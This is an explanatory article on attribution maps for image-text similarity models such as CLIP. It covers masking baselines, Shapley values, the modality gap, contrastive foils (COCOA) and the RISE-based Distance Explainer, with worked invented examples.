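# Explaining image-text similarity models: which parts of an image make it match a caption

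## Image-text similarity models and attribution maps

An image-text similarity model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single number for how well the two match. The best-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and SigLIP, a later family from Google. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, such a model should return a higher number for "a dog on the grass" than for "a bowl of soup". The model gives no explanation for the number. An attribution map partly explains it by marking which regions of the photograph raised the number and which lowered it.

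People use these models to search image collections by text, to sort pictures into categories without training a classifier for them, and as the visual part of larger models that can discuss an image. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 image encoders for this last use by combining each with three small language models. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP families ranked highest. Other current families are Meta's Perception Encoder and the Google DeepMind models that Cao, Chen and colleagues introduced in *TIPSv2* (2026).

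### Two encoders and one score

The model has two parts that share no information until the last step. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and a text encoder turns the caption into a vector of the same length. Each vector is called an embedding.

Nearly all current image encoders of this kind are Vision Transformers, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). A Vision Transformer divides an image into small squares called patches, turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers where each patch can take in information from all the others. The versions of CLIP that explanation researchers use most have 49 or 196 patches, in a 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 grid. The standard setting for SigLIP 2 is 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). The text encoder does something similar with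 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CLIP accepts up to 76 tokens and SigLIP 2 up to 64, so both suit captions better than long documents.

The image encoder must finally combine its many vectors into one embedding. CLIP's encoder carries an extra vector alongside the patches, called the class token, and builds the embedding from that alone. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final layer's outputs for the patches therefore play no part in the score. By then, any information about the dog has already passed into the class token, mixed with information from the rest of the picture. SigLIP 2 has no class token and uses a weighted blend of the patch vectors instead, but this is also a single vector that isn't divided into regions. As a result, we can't read off from either model's embedding which part of the image made it match the caption.

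The model then compares the two embeddings. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the embedding of caption $t$. The match score is their cosine similarity:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Some methods use the cosine distance, $1 - s$, which falls as the match improves.

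Because the encoders are independent, a search engine can compute and store the embeddings of millions of images in advance. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) highlight this use in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. The caption embedding $g(t)$ also stays the same when the image changes, so a researcher trying to explain a match can embed the caption once and score thousands of altered copies of the image against it.

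### What training does to the score

The meaning of a match score depends on how the model was trained. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, and first tried to train a model to predict the exact words that went with each image. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler system that ignored word order. Replacing word prediction with a matching task then made the simpler system four times as efficient.

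The matching task is called contrastive training. A batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions has $N^2$ possible image-caption pairs, of which only $N$ are correct. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ correct pairs and lower it for the other $N^2 - N$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 images and their captions, which gives more than a billion possible pairs at each step.

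In detail, let $s_{ij}$ be the match score of image $i$ with caption $j$. CLIP's training turns the scores of one image against all the captions in the batch into probabilities:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The loss for that image is $-\log p(i \mid i)$, which is small when the true caption gets most of the probability. Each caption has a corresponding loss computed over all the images, and training minimises the average of the image and caption losses. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in score. SigLIP classifies each of the $N^2$ image-caption pairs separately as a match or not, so the pairs in a batch do not compete for probability. It uses logistic regression, estimating the probability of a match as $\sigma(a s_{ij} + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function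 and $a$ and $b$ are learned constants.

Adding the same constant to every $s_{ij}$ does not change $p(j \mid i)$ or the loss. Training therefore fixes the differences between CLIP scores but leaves their general level fairly free. A score of 0.27 does not mean a 27 per cent match, and it can be a good score, partly because image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space (the modality gap).

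Small differences in similarity can have large effects on the probabilities CLIP assigns to captions. The multiplier $1/\tau$ is about 100 in the released CLIP models, and the corresponding constant in SigLIP 2 is about 112 (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*). If one caption's similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's, CLIP's formula gives it $e^{5}$, or roughly 148, times the probability of the other.

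Image-text similarity models can classify images without task-specific training. A user writes each category name as a short caption, scores the image against each caption and picks the category with the highest score. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

The matching task trains the model only to pair whole images with whole captions, without telling it where each object is. Any link between a region and a word is a by-product of this training, and often a weak one. Cao and colleagues report that even recent models have difficulty aligning individual patches with the text that describes them.

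### Attribution maps, targets and baselines

An attribution map divides an image into $n$ regions, which may be patches, larger squares or object outlines. It gives each region $i$ a value $\phi_i$, which is positive if the region raises the number being explained and negative if it lowers it. Software usually draws these values as a coloured overlay. First-order attribution gives values to single regions or single words, while second-order attribution scores pairs, such as one word with one region.

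The explained image is the picture that receives the values, and the reference is whatever the model compares it with. Here the reference is a caption, but it can also be a class label or a second image. For product search, *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) describes discarding the text encoder and comparing photographs with photographs.

The explanation target is the single number that the method has to explain, and a model offers several. For a caption, the obvious choice is the match score $s(x,t)$, which Zhao and colleagues and Baniecki and colleagues both use. Baniecki and colleagues first multiply it by the model's constant, which scales the map's values without changing their order. Another possible target is the probability that CLIP assigns to this caption among ten candidates. The map can then look quite different, because a region that doesn't affect the chosen caption's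 score can still raise its probability by lowering a rival caption's score.

Methods fall into two broad families. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Internal methods use the model's features, attention weights or gradients. Gradients measure how fast the score responds to a tiny change in the input or in an intermediate layer.

Hiding is less simple than it sounds. An encoder built for 196 patches ordinarily expects 196 patches, so something has to go where the hidden region was. That something is the baseline value. A mask records which regions stay. If $S$ is the set of regions that stay and $b$ is the baseline image, the masked image $x_S$ has

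$$(x_S)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ b_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

and the effect of hiding region $i$ alone is $s(x,t) - s(x_{\text{all but } i},t)$.

Researchers disagree about $b$. Baniecki and colleagues set hidden patches to zero after the usual colour normalisation. Normalisation subtracts an average colour, so zero corresponds to a dull grey. Moeller and colleagues use a black image. Others blur the hidden region or fill it with material from other pictures. The choice of $b$ also affects some gradient methods. Moeller and colleagues add up gradients along a straight path from the black image to the real one, so their values are relative to black even though they don't mask any part of the image.

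Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ in three respects: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results as one value per feature. They trace the logic of removing features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. Masked images meet that condition only roughly. Covering a dog with a grey patch removes the dog but also adds a grey shape with sharp edges, and the model may have been trained on few such images.

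### A small example

In an invented example, a model gives a match score of 0.27 to the caption "a dog on the grass" and a photograph showing only a dog on a lawn. When a researcher covers the dog with grey, the score falls to 0.22. When the researcher covers only the grass, the score stays at 0.27. The simplest attribution map gives each region the drop in score caused by covering it, so the dog gets 0.05 and the grass gets zero.

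The researcher may conclude that the score for this image and this caption depends on the pixels where the dog was, and that greying them out lowers the score by 0.05. That is a large drop at CLIP's scale. If another caption's score did not change, the true caption's odds against it would fall by the factor of 148 computed above.

The dog accounts for 0.05 of the 0.27 only under this way of hiding it. A black patch might have lowered the score by 0.03 and a blur by 0.07. The shape of the mask also matters. A cut-out that follows the animal's outline leaves a dog-shaped silhouette, which the encoder may still represent as somewhat dog-like, whereas a square patch removes the outline along with some of the lawn.

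The remaining 0.22 cannot all be attributed to the grass either. Suppose the researcher covers both regions, so that the whole picture is grey, and the score is 0.15. The image still gets this score even though it has no content to match the caption. The picture's content therefore raises the score by 0.12, from 0.15 to 0.27, and 0.05 is a much larger share of that rise than of the full 0.27.

Covering the grass doesn't change the score when the dog is visible, but it lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.15 when the dog is already covered. So the grass does matter to the score, but a visible dog makes up for its absence, perhaps because dogs and lawns so often appear together in photographs. Covering a region can also leave the score unchanged because some parts of it raise the score and others lower it, and these effects cancel. Parts that lower the score do occur with real models. Baniecki and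 colleagues found that hiding well-chosen parts of an image and its caption can raise CLIP's score above that of the original pair.

One response is to average each region's effect over the orders in which the regions could be hidden. Hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.05 if it goes first and 0.12 if it goes second, an average of 0.085. Hiding the grass lowers it by nothing if it goes first and 0.07 if it goes second, an average of 0.035. The averages add up to 0.12, the full rise that the picture's content produced. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It gives the grass some credit, but it raises the dog's share from 0.05 to 0.085 even though the model, the picture and the grey fill are unchanged, and no single act of hiding lowered the score by 0.085. Moeller and colleagues, citing a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues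 that attribution methods have fundamental limits, urge particular caution about reading such values as predictions of what would happen if a feature were different.

The example also doesn't connect the dog in the picture to the word "dog". The caption entered the calculation already encoded as a single vector, so the loss of 0.05 is a loss of similarity to the whole caption. Two regions have only four masks, so the researcher could try them all. A grid of 196 patches has $2^{196}$ masks, so any method that hides patches can test only a sample of them.

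## How a class label, a second image and a caption differ as the reference

Researchers built most attribution methods for image classifiers, where the reference is a class label. They later applied them to pairs of images, and then to images and captions. The meaning of the resulting map changes a good deal between these uses, even though the calculation is nearly the same.

### Three targets, each along one direction

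An ordinary classifier has no second encoder. Its last layer stores a vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and combines them with $h(x)$, the features that earlier layers computed from the image. For the other two references, let $u(x)$ be the explained image's embedding scaled to length one, and $v(t)$ the caption's embedding scaled in the same way. The explanation targets are then

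$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{class label } c:&\quad z_c(x) = w_c\cdot h(x) + b_c\\
\text{second image } r:&\quad s(x,r) = u(x)\cdot u(r)\\
\text{caption } t:&\quad s(x,t) = u(x)\cdot v(t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Once the user has chosen a reference, its vector stays fixed, whether that is $w_c$ for a class label, $u(r)$ for a second image or $v(t)$ for a caption. Only the explained image's vector changes as a method alters the image, and the target measures how far that vector extends along one direction. All three targets can be computed for altered copies of the image, as masking methods require, and differentiated, as gradient methods require. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, therefore applied three existing methods for classifiers to cosine similarities without modifying them. When CLIP is used as a classifier, the embedding of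 "a photo of a dog" takes the place of $w_c$.

The cosines do differ from the class score in one way, because they divide out the length of the image's embedding. Let $a$ be the amount of $f(x)$ that lies along the caption's direction, and $e$ the length of everything at right angles to it. Then

$$s(x,t) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+e^2}}$$

A parked car behind a dog might add to $e$ without changing $a$. Hiding the car would then raise the score for "a dog", so the map would give the car a negative value, even though a car is not evidence against a dog. In the classifier, by contrast, features orthogonal to $w_c$ do not affect $z_c$.

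### Rival labels and the missing zero

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, and its probabilities for them add up to one. This gives every explanation of a probability a built-in comparison. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the gradient of the log probability with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_h \log p_c = w_c - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

The direction that raises a class's probability is its own vector minus an average of all the class vectors, with the most weight on the most likely classes. If "horse" is the main alternative to "zebra", the stripes raise the probability of "zebra", but the four legs have little effect because horses have them too.

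When the reference is a single caption, there are no other captions to compare it with. CLIP's training only loosely constrains the overall level of its scores, so no particular score separates matches from mismatches. SigLIP is a partial exception. Its estimated probability of a match is $\sigma(a s+b)$, where $s$ is the score and $a$ and $b$ are learned constants, and it reaches one half at $s=-b/a$. But SigLIP learned those constants from batches in which nearly all the pairs were mismatches, so that score isn't a neutral midpoint for other uses.

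The lack of a meaningful zero point in the similarity score doesn't matter when a method subtracts one masked score from another, because any constant offset cancels. But it makes it hard to tell whether a region's contribution of 0.05 is a large share of the match, or whether there is a match to explain.

### What a second image fixes

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) published the first quantitative study of explanations for image similarity, *Why do These Match?*, using fashion products and animal photographs. They adapted four methods for explaining classifiers, most of them perturbation methods. With two images, a perturbation method can mask only the one being explained, which takes one run of the model per mask, or both, which takes $N \times M$ runs for $N$ masks of one and $M$ of the other. Masking both can also give conflicting results. In the paper's example, two garments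 count as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Hiding the button on one garment lowers the similarity, but hiding it on both keeps the similarity high.

When the reference is a second image, either image can be explained, and swapping them usually gives a different map. For example, a ring might match a necklace because of its black parts, while the necklace matches the ring because it is golden. A caption has words instead of regions, so only the image can have this kind of map. Some methods, such as RELAX, use the image as its own reference. The cosine then starts at exactly 1, so hiding a region can never raise it, whereas an image's cosine with a caption is never close to 1.

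A map for an image pair can also fail to show why the images match. If the necklace is the only object in its photograph, the user learns almost nothing from a map that highlights it. The useful information is that the necklace's colour resembles the ring's, so Plummer and colleagues attach an attribute word such as "golden" to each map.

Two images can be alike in many ways, of which colour is one. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million human judgements of similarity. Annotators saw three generated images and picked the one that differed most in a stated respect, such as lighting, pose or background. The dataset has 24,342 sets of three images, each paired with more than ten respects on average, for a total of 257,391 combinations. Two randomly chosen human answers agreed 67.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent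 for guessing. LPIPS and DreamSim, two established measures that give the same similarity number whatever the respect, matched human answers only 46.2 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model given the respect in words, reached 58.4 per cent. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on their data came within 2.8 points of the human figure.

They chose images that differ in several respects at once, so the shortfall would probably be smaller for three random photographs, where one often differs from the other two in every way. Still, the cosine between two CLIP image embeddings is also a single number, computed without specifying the respect in which the images are compared. A map of it mixes object, pose, background, colour and style, and a region could be strongly highlighted because of any of them.

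A photograph is an ambiguous query, because a picture of a dog on a sofa can reasonably resemble a cat on a sofa more than a dog in a field. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, show the effect of this ambiguity on a very easy task, telling dogs from cats. When they searched a collection with a text query, CLIP scored 99.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how near the top the right pictures rank. With a photograph as the query, it scored 87.1. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two recent encoders trained without text, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with photographs. Extra examples remove most of the ambiguity. CLIP classified 84.2 per cent of the pictures correctly from one labelled photograph per class and 99.7 per cent from sixteen, about the same as from text.

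Other researchers blame CLIP's training for its weaker results with image queries. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that the training loss involves only image-text similarities and so leaves image-image similarities unconstrained. Herzog and Wang answer that an image's cosines with $d$ suitably varied captions determine its whole $d$-entry embedding, and therefore its cosine with every other image. This shows that image-image similarities aren't arbitrary, but not that they are useful. Their comparison of two models is better evidence against blaming the training. SigLIP 2 is trained partly by comparing images with images and the original SigLIP isn't, yet their distributions of image-image similarity are almost identical. The weaker results therefore seem to come more from ambiguity about what in the query image should match than from faulty similarity values. A map that uses one photograph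 as its reference has the same ambiguity.

### What a caption leaves out

A caption names a few things and omits the rest. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance and describe how it affects the image encoder. The encoder computes an image's embedding without access to the caption, so during training it can't adapt the embedding to what the caption mentions. It does best on average by giving the most weight to what captions usually mention, mainly the most prominent objects, and less to colours, textures and surroundings.

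Schrodi and colleagues tested this with generated images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The captions always named the digit. When they also named more of the other properties, with the images unchanged, the trained models favoured the digit less and became more accurate. The researchers also trained five models, each with a different property named in every caption, and each model came to favour that property. The preference for objects depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is in its image. Overall word frequency doesn't explain it, because words for attributes are more common than words for objects in LAION-2B, a large set of web images with captions.

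The area something covers in a picture is a poor guide to its value in the map. If captions seldom mention floors, the embedding may contain little information about them, so hiding a floor that fills half the photograph may barely change the score for "a wooden floor". A weak value could therefore mean either that a region doesn't fit the caption or that the embedding contains little information about that region.

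### The modality gap

Captions also score lower than images because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, whatever the caption. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed this with 5,000 images and their captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The average image embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length one. Two images had an average cosine of 0.47, and two captions 0.51. If these figures all come from the same embeddings, an image and an arbitrary caption have an average cosine of about 0.15, since $0.47 + 0.51 - 2(0.15) \approx 0.82^2$. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports lower averages, about 0.3 within each kind and near zero between images and captions, so it is safer to measure them on the model being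 explained than to copy them from a paper.

Matching captions score higher than arbitrary ones, but their scores fall within a narrow band. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP gave about 567,000 matching pairs from COCO a mean score of 0.305. About 87 per cent scored between 0.25 and 0.35, and only eight pairs reached 0.45. By Liang and colleagues' figures, an unrelated photograph therefore typically scores higher against an image than the image's own caption does. A cosine of 0.3 means that 91 per cent of the squared length of the image's embedding is perpendicular to the caption's embedding.

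*Modest-Align* treats the low scores as a sign that most of the pairs match only weakly. The difference between datasets gives this some support. In Visual Genome, where the texts usually describe a single region of a picture, 83 per cent of pairs scored below 0.30, against 43 per cent in COCO. But a low cosine is weak evidence of a poor caption when the modality gap lowers the scores of good captions too. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) likewise finds that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones but still far below 1.

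Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder already confines its embeddings to a narrow cone, and that different random initializations produce different cones. Two encoders' embeddings therefore start apart, and Liang and colleagues argue that contrastive training keeps them apart. Schrodi and colleagues doubt that initialization is the main cause, because in their digit experiments training closed even a large initial gap when the captions described everything in the images. They attribute the gap to an information imbalance between images and captions, and on real data they found a larger gap after cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length.

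In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) used no text. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on differently altered copies of the same digit images. At low temperatures, including CLIP's value of about 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at first and then separated. The altered copies don't share all their information, so this imbalance could have contributed to the gap. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap depended on the temperature while the data stayed the same. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and mismatched pairs.

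Whatever its cause, the gap has a direct effect on maps. Let $\bar v$ be the average of many scaled caption embeddings, and write $v(t) = \bar v + d(t)$, so that $d(t)$ is what sets this caption apart. Then

$$s(x,t) = u(x)\cdot \bar v + u(x)\cdot d(t)$$

The term $u(x)\cdot\bar v$ is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect how captions rank for a fixed image. But each mask changes $u(x)$, and with it this term. Part of each region's value in a map made from a single caption therefore reflects how much the region makes the image resemble captions in general.

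Moving image and text embeddings closer together after training does not reliably help. Schrodi and colleagues found that a few entries of the embedding produce most of the gap, but accuracy fell sharply when they set those entries to zero and only partly recovered as they removed more. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that a smaller average gap does not guarantee better classification, because classification depends on relative scores. Subtracting another caption's score removes the term common to both scores without changing the embeddings.

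### Subtracting a foil

Lin and colleagues developed this subtraction into a method called contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA. The user supplies a corpus $C$, which is a set of references that represent the thing of interest, and a foil, which is a set of $m$ alternatives $q_1,\dots,q_m$. The explanation target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

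$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} s(x,c) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(x,q_j)$$

The references can be images or captions. Write $v(\cdot)$ for the scaled embedding of either kind. Each similarity is a dot product with $u(x)$, and $u(x)$ is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sums:

$$\gamma(x) = u(x)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} v(c) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v(q_j)\right)$$

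COCOA's target is therefore also a dot product with one fixed direction, from the average foil towards the average corpus member, so any method that works for a single caption works here too. If the references are captions, $\bar v$ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

The subtraction also provides the missing zero point. With one caption $t$ and one foil $q$, the target is zero when the image matches both equally well. Under CLIP's probability formula, the target is proportional to the log odds between the two captions, $\log\,(p(t)/p(q)) = (s(x,t)-s(x,q))/\tau$. With more foils, COCOA subtracts an average similar to the one a classifier's probability subtracts automatically, except that COCOA weights every alternative equally.

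An invented example shows the cancellation. Suppose embeddings have four entries, for dog, cat, beach and everything else. The caption "a dog on a beach" has the embedding $(0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)$, and the foil "a cat on a beach" has $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A photograph of a dog on a beach has $(0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.93)$. Its cat entry is 0.1 because dogs look a little like cats. Hiding the beach sets the beach entry to zero, and hiding the dog sets both animal entries to zero. In each case the last entry grows to keep the embedding's length at one.

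| Picture | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat on a beach" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Beach hidden | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Dog hidden | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In the map for the lone caption, the dog gets 0.18 and the beach 0.16. With the caption about a cat as the foil, the dog gets 0.12 and the beach gets zero, because the contrast direction, $(0.6, -0.6, 0, 0)$, has no beach component. Both maps are correct, since the beach helps the picture match its caption but doesn't help distinguish that caption from the one about a cat. With "a dog in a forest" as the foil, the beach would keep its value and the dog would lose most of its own.

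Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of a foil on image references. For ImageNet they used SimCLR, an encoder trained on images alone, with 100 photographs of one class as the corpus and 1,500 random training images as the foil. They tested the maps in two ways. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores pixels in the order that the map ranks them, while deletion blurs the highest-ranked pixels first. At each step a separate classifier, working from the embedding, gives the probability of the corpus's class. A good map has a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve. With RISE, a method that scores many randomly masked copies of the image, the results for pictures from the corpus's own class were:

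| Reference | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself, no foil | 0.396 | 0.160 |
| The image itself, with foil | 0.424 | 0.141 |
| Class photographs, no foil | 0.394 | 0.166 |
| Class photographs, with foil | 0.456 | 0.126 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.269 | 0.268 |

Without a foil, 100 photographs of the right class did no better than the image itself. Adding the foil to the class photographs improved both measures for all three attribution methods on all three datasets. With each method, insertion improved most on X-rays that were either normal or abnormal, where RISE's value rose from 0.701 to 0.840. The foil also helped when the explained image came from a different class than the class photographs. In that case the probabilities on ImageNet were tiny, but RISE's insertion value roughly doubled, from 0.00048, about the level of a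 random ranking, to 0.00095.

The test somewhat favours COCOA. A classifier's probability for one class rises when a rival class's score falls, so maps that take rivals into account tend to do better. It is still a fairer measure than the contrastive similarity itself, which Lin and colleagues also report and describe as a sanity check. Varying the foil from 100 to 5,000 images made little difference, and even a corpus of one image could work well.

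For captions, the only evidence comes from looking at the maps. Lin and colleagues used CLIP with a corpus of one sentence, "This is a photo of a P", and filled in P by hand. The foil was either one sentence of the same form or a long list of such sentences made from the categories of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures. In a picture with a bicycle and a car, the map moved from one to the other when they changed P. With single foils, the maps separated a bee from a flower, a dog from a cat and a mountain from clouds, whichever of the two was the corpus. They note that the method can't explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about.

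The evidence is a handful of chosen pictures, with no reported error rate. Lin and colleagues compare the caption maps with maps that use the image as its own reference, but not with maps for the same caption without a foil. The pictures therefore show that a caption can direct a map to a chosen object, but not how much of that is due to the foil.

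## Hiding parts of the image and measuring the distance to the caption

A foil changes the number that a map explains. With or without a foil, the most direct way to trace that number back to regions of the image is to hide regions and score what remains. Distance Explainer does this for captions. It adapts RISE, a method for classifiers, and most of its behaviour is easier to understand by starting with RISE.

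### RISE

RISE hides random combinations of regions and credits each region with the scores the image gets while that region is visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as an average over random masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\,]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class being explained. The mask is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and $\odot$ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels become zero.

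To make a mask for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, which softens the edges between cells. Then they cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset, so the cells fall in slightly different places each time. Masking every pixel independently would create far more possible masks to sample from, and scattered changes to single pixels can make a classifier's score jump erratically.

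The classifier scores all $N$ masked copies, and the map is the average of the masks, each weighted by its score:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a cell is visible. As Covert and colleagues note, this matches the definition above only if one ignores the smoothing, which gives masks values between 0 and 1.

In one example, the classifier ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers still use it as a control for methods that rely on the model's internals, as in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026).

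A RISE value is an average score, not the effect of a region, and the difference matters a good deal when the score is a cosine. In the earlier invented example of a dog on a lawn, the match score averages 0.27 over the two masks that show the dog (0.27 and 0.27) and 0.245 over the two that show the grass (0.27 and 0.22), so the two regions look almost equally important. Subtracting the average score while each region is hidden gives 0.085 for the dog and 0.035 for the grass. These equal their Shapley values, though the two calculations generally differ with more than two regions. The subtraction never changes the order of the regions, but without it, most of each value is a level that all regions share.

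### From class scores to distances

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, kept RISE's masks and replaced the class score with a distance between two embeddings. A later version of their paper appeared at the XAI-2026 conference. The procedure is:

1. Encode the reference once and keep its vector.
2. Mask the explained image at random, as in RISE, and encode the result.
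3. Compute the cosine distance $d_i$ between the two vectors.
4. Repeat for all the masks and rank them by distance.
5. Keep the 10 per cent of masks with the lowest distances and the 10 per cent with the highest, and discard the rest.
6. Add up the masks in each group, and subtract the high-distance total from the low-distance total.

If $L$ is the low-distance group, $H$ the high-distance group and $k$ the number of masks in each, the map is, up to a constant factor,

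$$A(\lambda) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in L} M_i(\lambda) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in H} M_i(\lambda)$$

A region's value is positive if showing it brings the image closer to the reference and negative if showing it moves the image farther away. By default, there are 1,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid with half the image visible, and the closest and farthest groups have 100 masks each. If a pixel is visible in 60 of the closest 100 and 40 of the farthest 100, its value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

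The value is a difference between two frequencies, and the distances affect it only through their ranking. Suppose the four masks of the dog and the grass are split into a closer half and a farther half. The dog is visible in both of the closer masks and neither of the farther ones, so its value is 1. The grass is visible in one mask from each half, so its value is 0, even though it affected the distance when the dog was hidden.

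Meijer and Bos chose the selection rule by looking at maps for one pair of photographs, a bee and a fly. The closest masks alone gave almost the same pattern as the farthest masks alone with the sign reversed, so they combined the two groups to average out noise. Taking more than 10 per cent from each end changed little, and masks from the middle of the ranking contained hardly any signal. These are sensible checks, but a rule tuned on a pair of images may not be the best one for captions, and it discards the results of 80 per cent of the encoder runs.

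### Why Meijer and Bos dropped the weights

Weighting each mask by its distance, as RISE does with class scores, gave all the masks nearly the same weight, because the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001 from one masked image to the next. Weights proportional to $a^{d}$, with $a$ around 20, exaggerated the differences, but every image needed a new value of $a$, and a handful of masks often dominated the sum, so their shapes showed up in the map. Keeping a fixed percentage of masks avoids both problems.

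Nearly equal weights are so harmful because of the level they share. Suppose the distances average 0.75. Among 1,000 random masks, one pixel might by chance be visible in 530 and another in 470. RISE's formula would give them scores of about 0.80 and 0.71 even if neither pixel had any effect on the distance. This problem is smaller with a classifier, because hiding the object can lower the probability from near 1 to near 0.

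The figure of 0.0001 is hard to reconcile with the first remedy, since $20^{0.0001}$ is only 1.0003. It may be the gap between neighbouring distances in the ranking. A thousand distances spread evenly over a range of 0.1 would be 0.0001 apart, and that range would be wide enough for the remedy to have an effect.

Correlation can also remove the shared level, as ranking does, because it subtracts the average score first. Two papers on face recognition use the scores differently. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) presents S-RISE, which keeps similarity scores as weights. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) presents CorrRISE, which correlates each pixel's mask values with the scores. Correlation uses every mask and seems a natural alternative to the selection step, so it would be useful to compare the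 two on captions.

### The two set-ups and their maps

Meijer and Bos tested image pairs and image-caption pairs on different models. For image pairs they used classifiers trained on ImageNet, mostly ResNet50, and treated the 1,000 class outputs as the embedding. They acknowledge that this isn't a typical embedding space, but each entry has a known meaning. The vectors also get shorter when the classifier is unsure, which would shrink straight-line distances. This is one reason they prefer the cosine. For image-caption pairs they used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 entries, and the caption was always the reference. Because the two kinds of pairs used different models, differences between their maps can't be attributed to the captions alone.

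Meijer and Bos paired a photograph of a bee on a flower with several captions. For "a bee" they expected only the insect to stand out, for "a bee sitting on a flower" both objects, and for "a fly" only the parts that bees share with flies. They used "a flower" to test whether CLIP would pick up the less prominent object. The simplest case was a photograph of a labradoodle with the caption "a labradoodle", which had one prominent object and a plain description. They judged the results for captions to be comparable overall to those for image pairs, though noisier at the default settings. With a suitable grid, parts of the bee such as its wings stood out distinctly.

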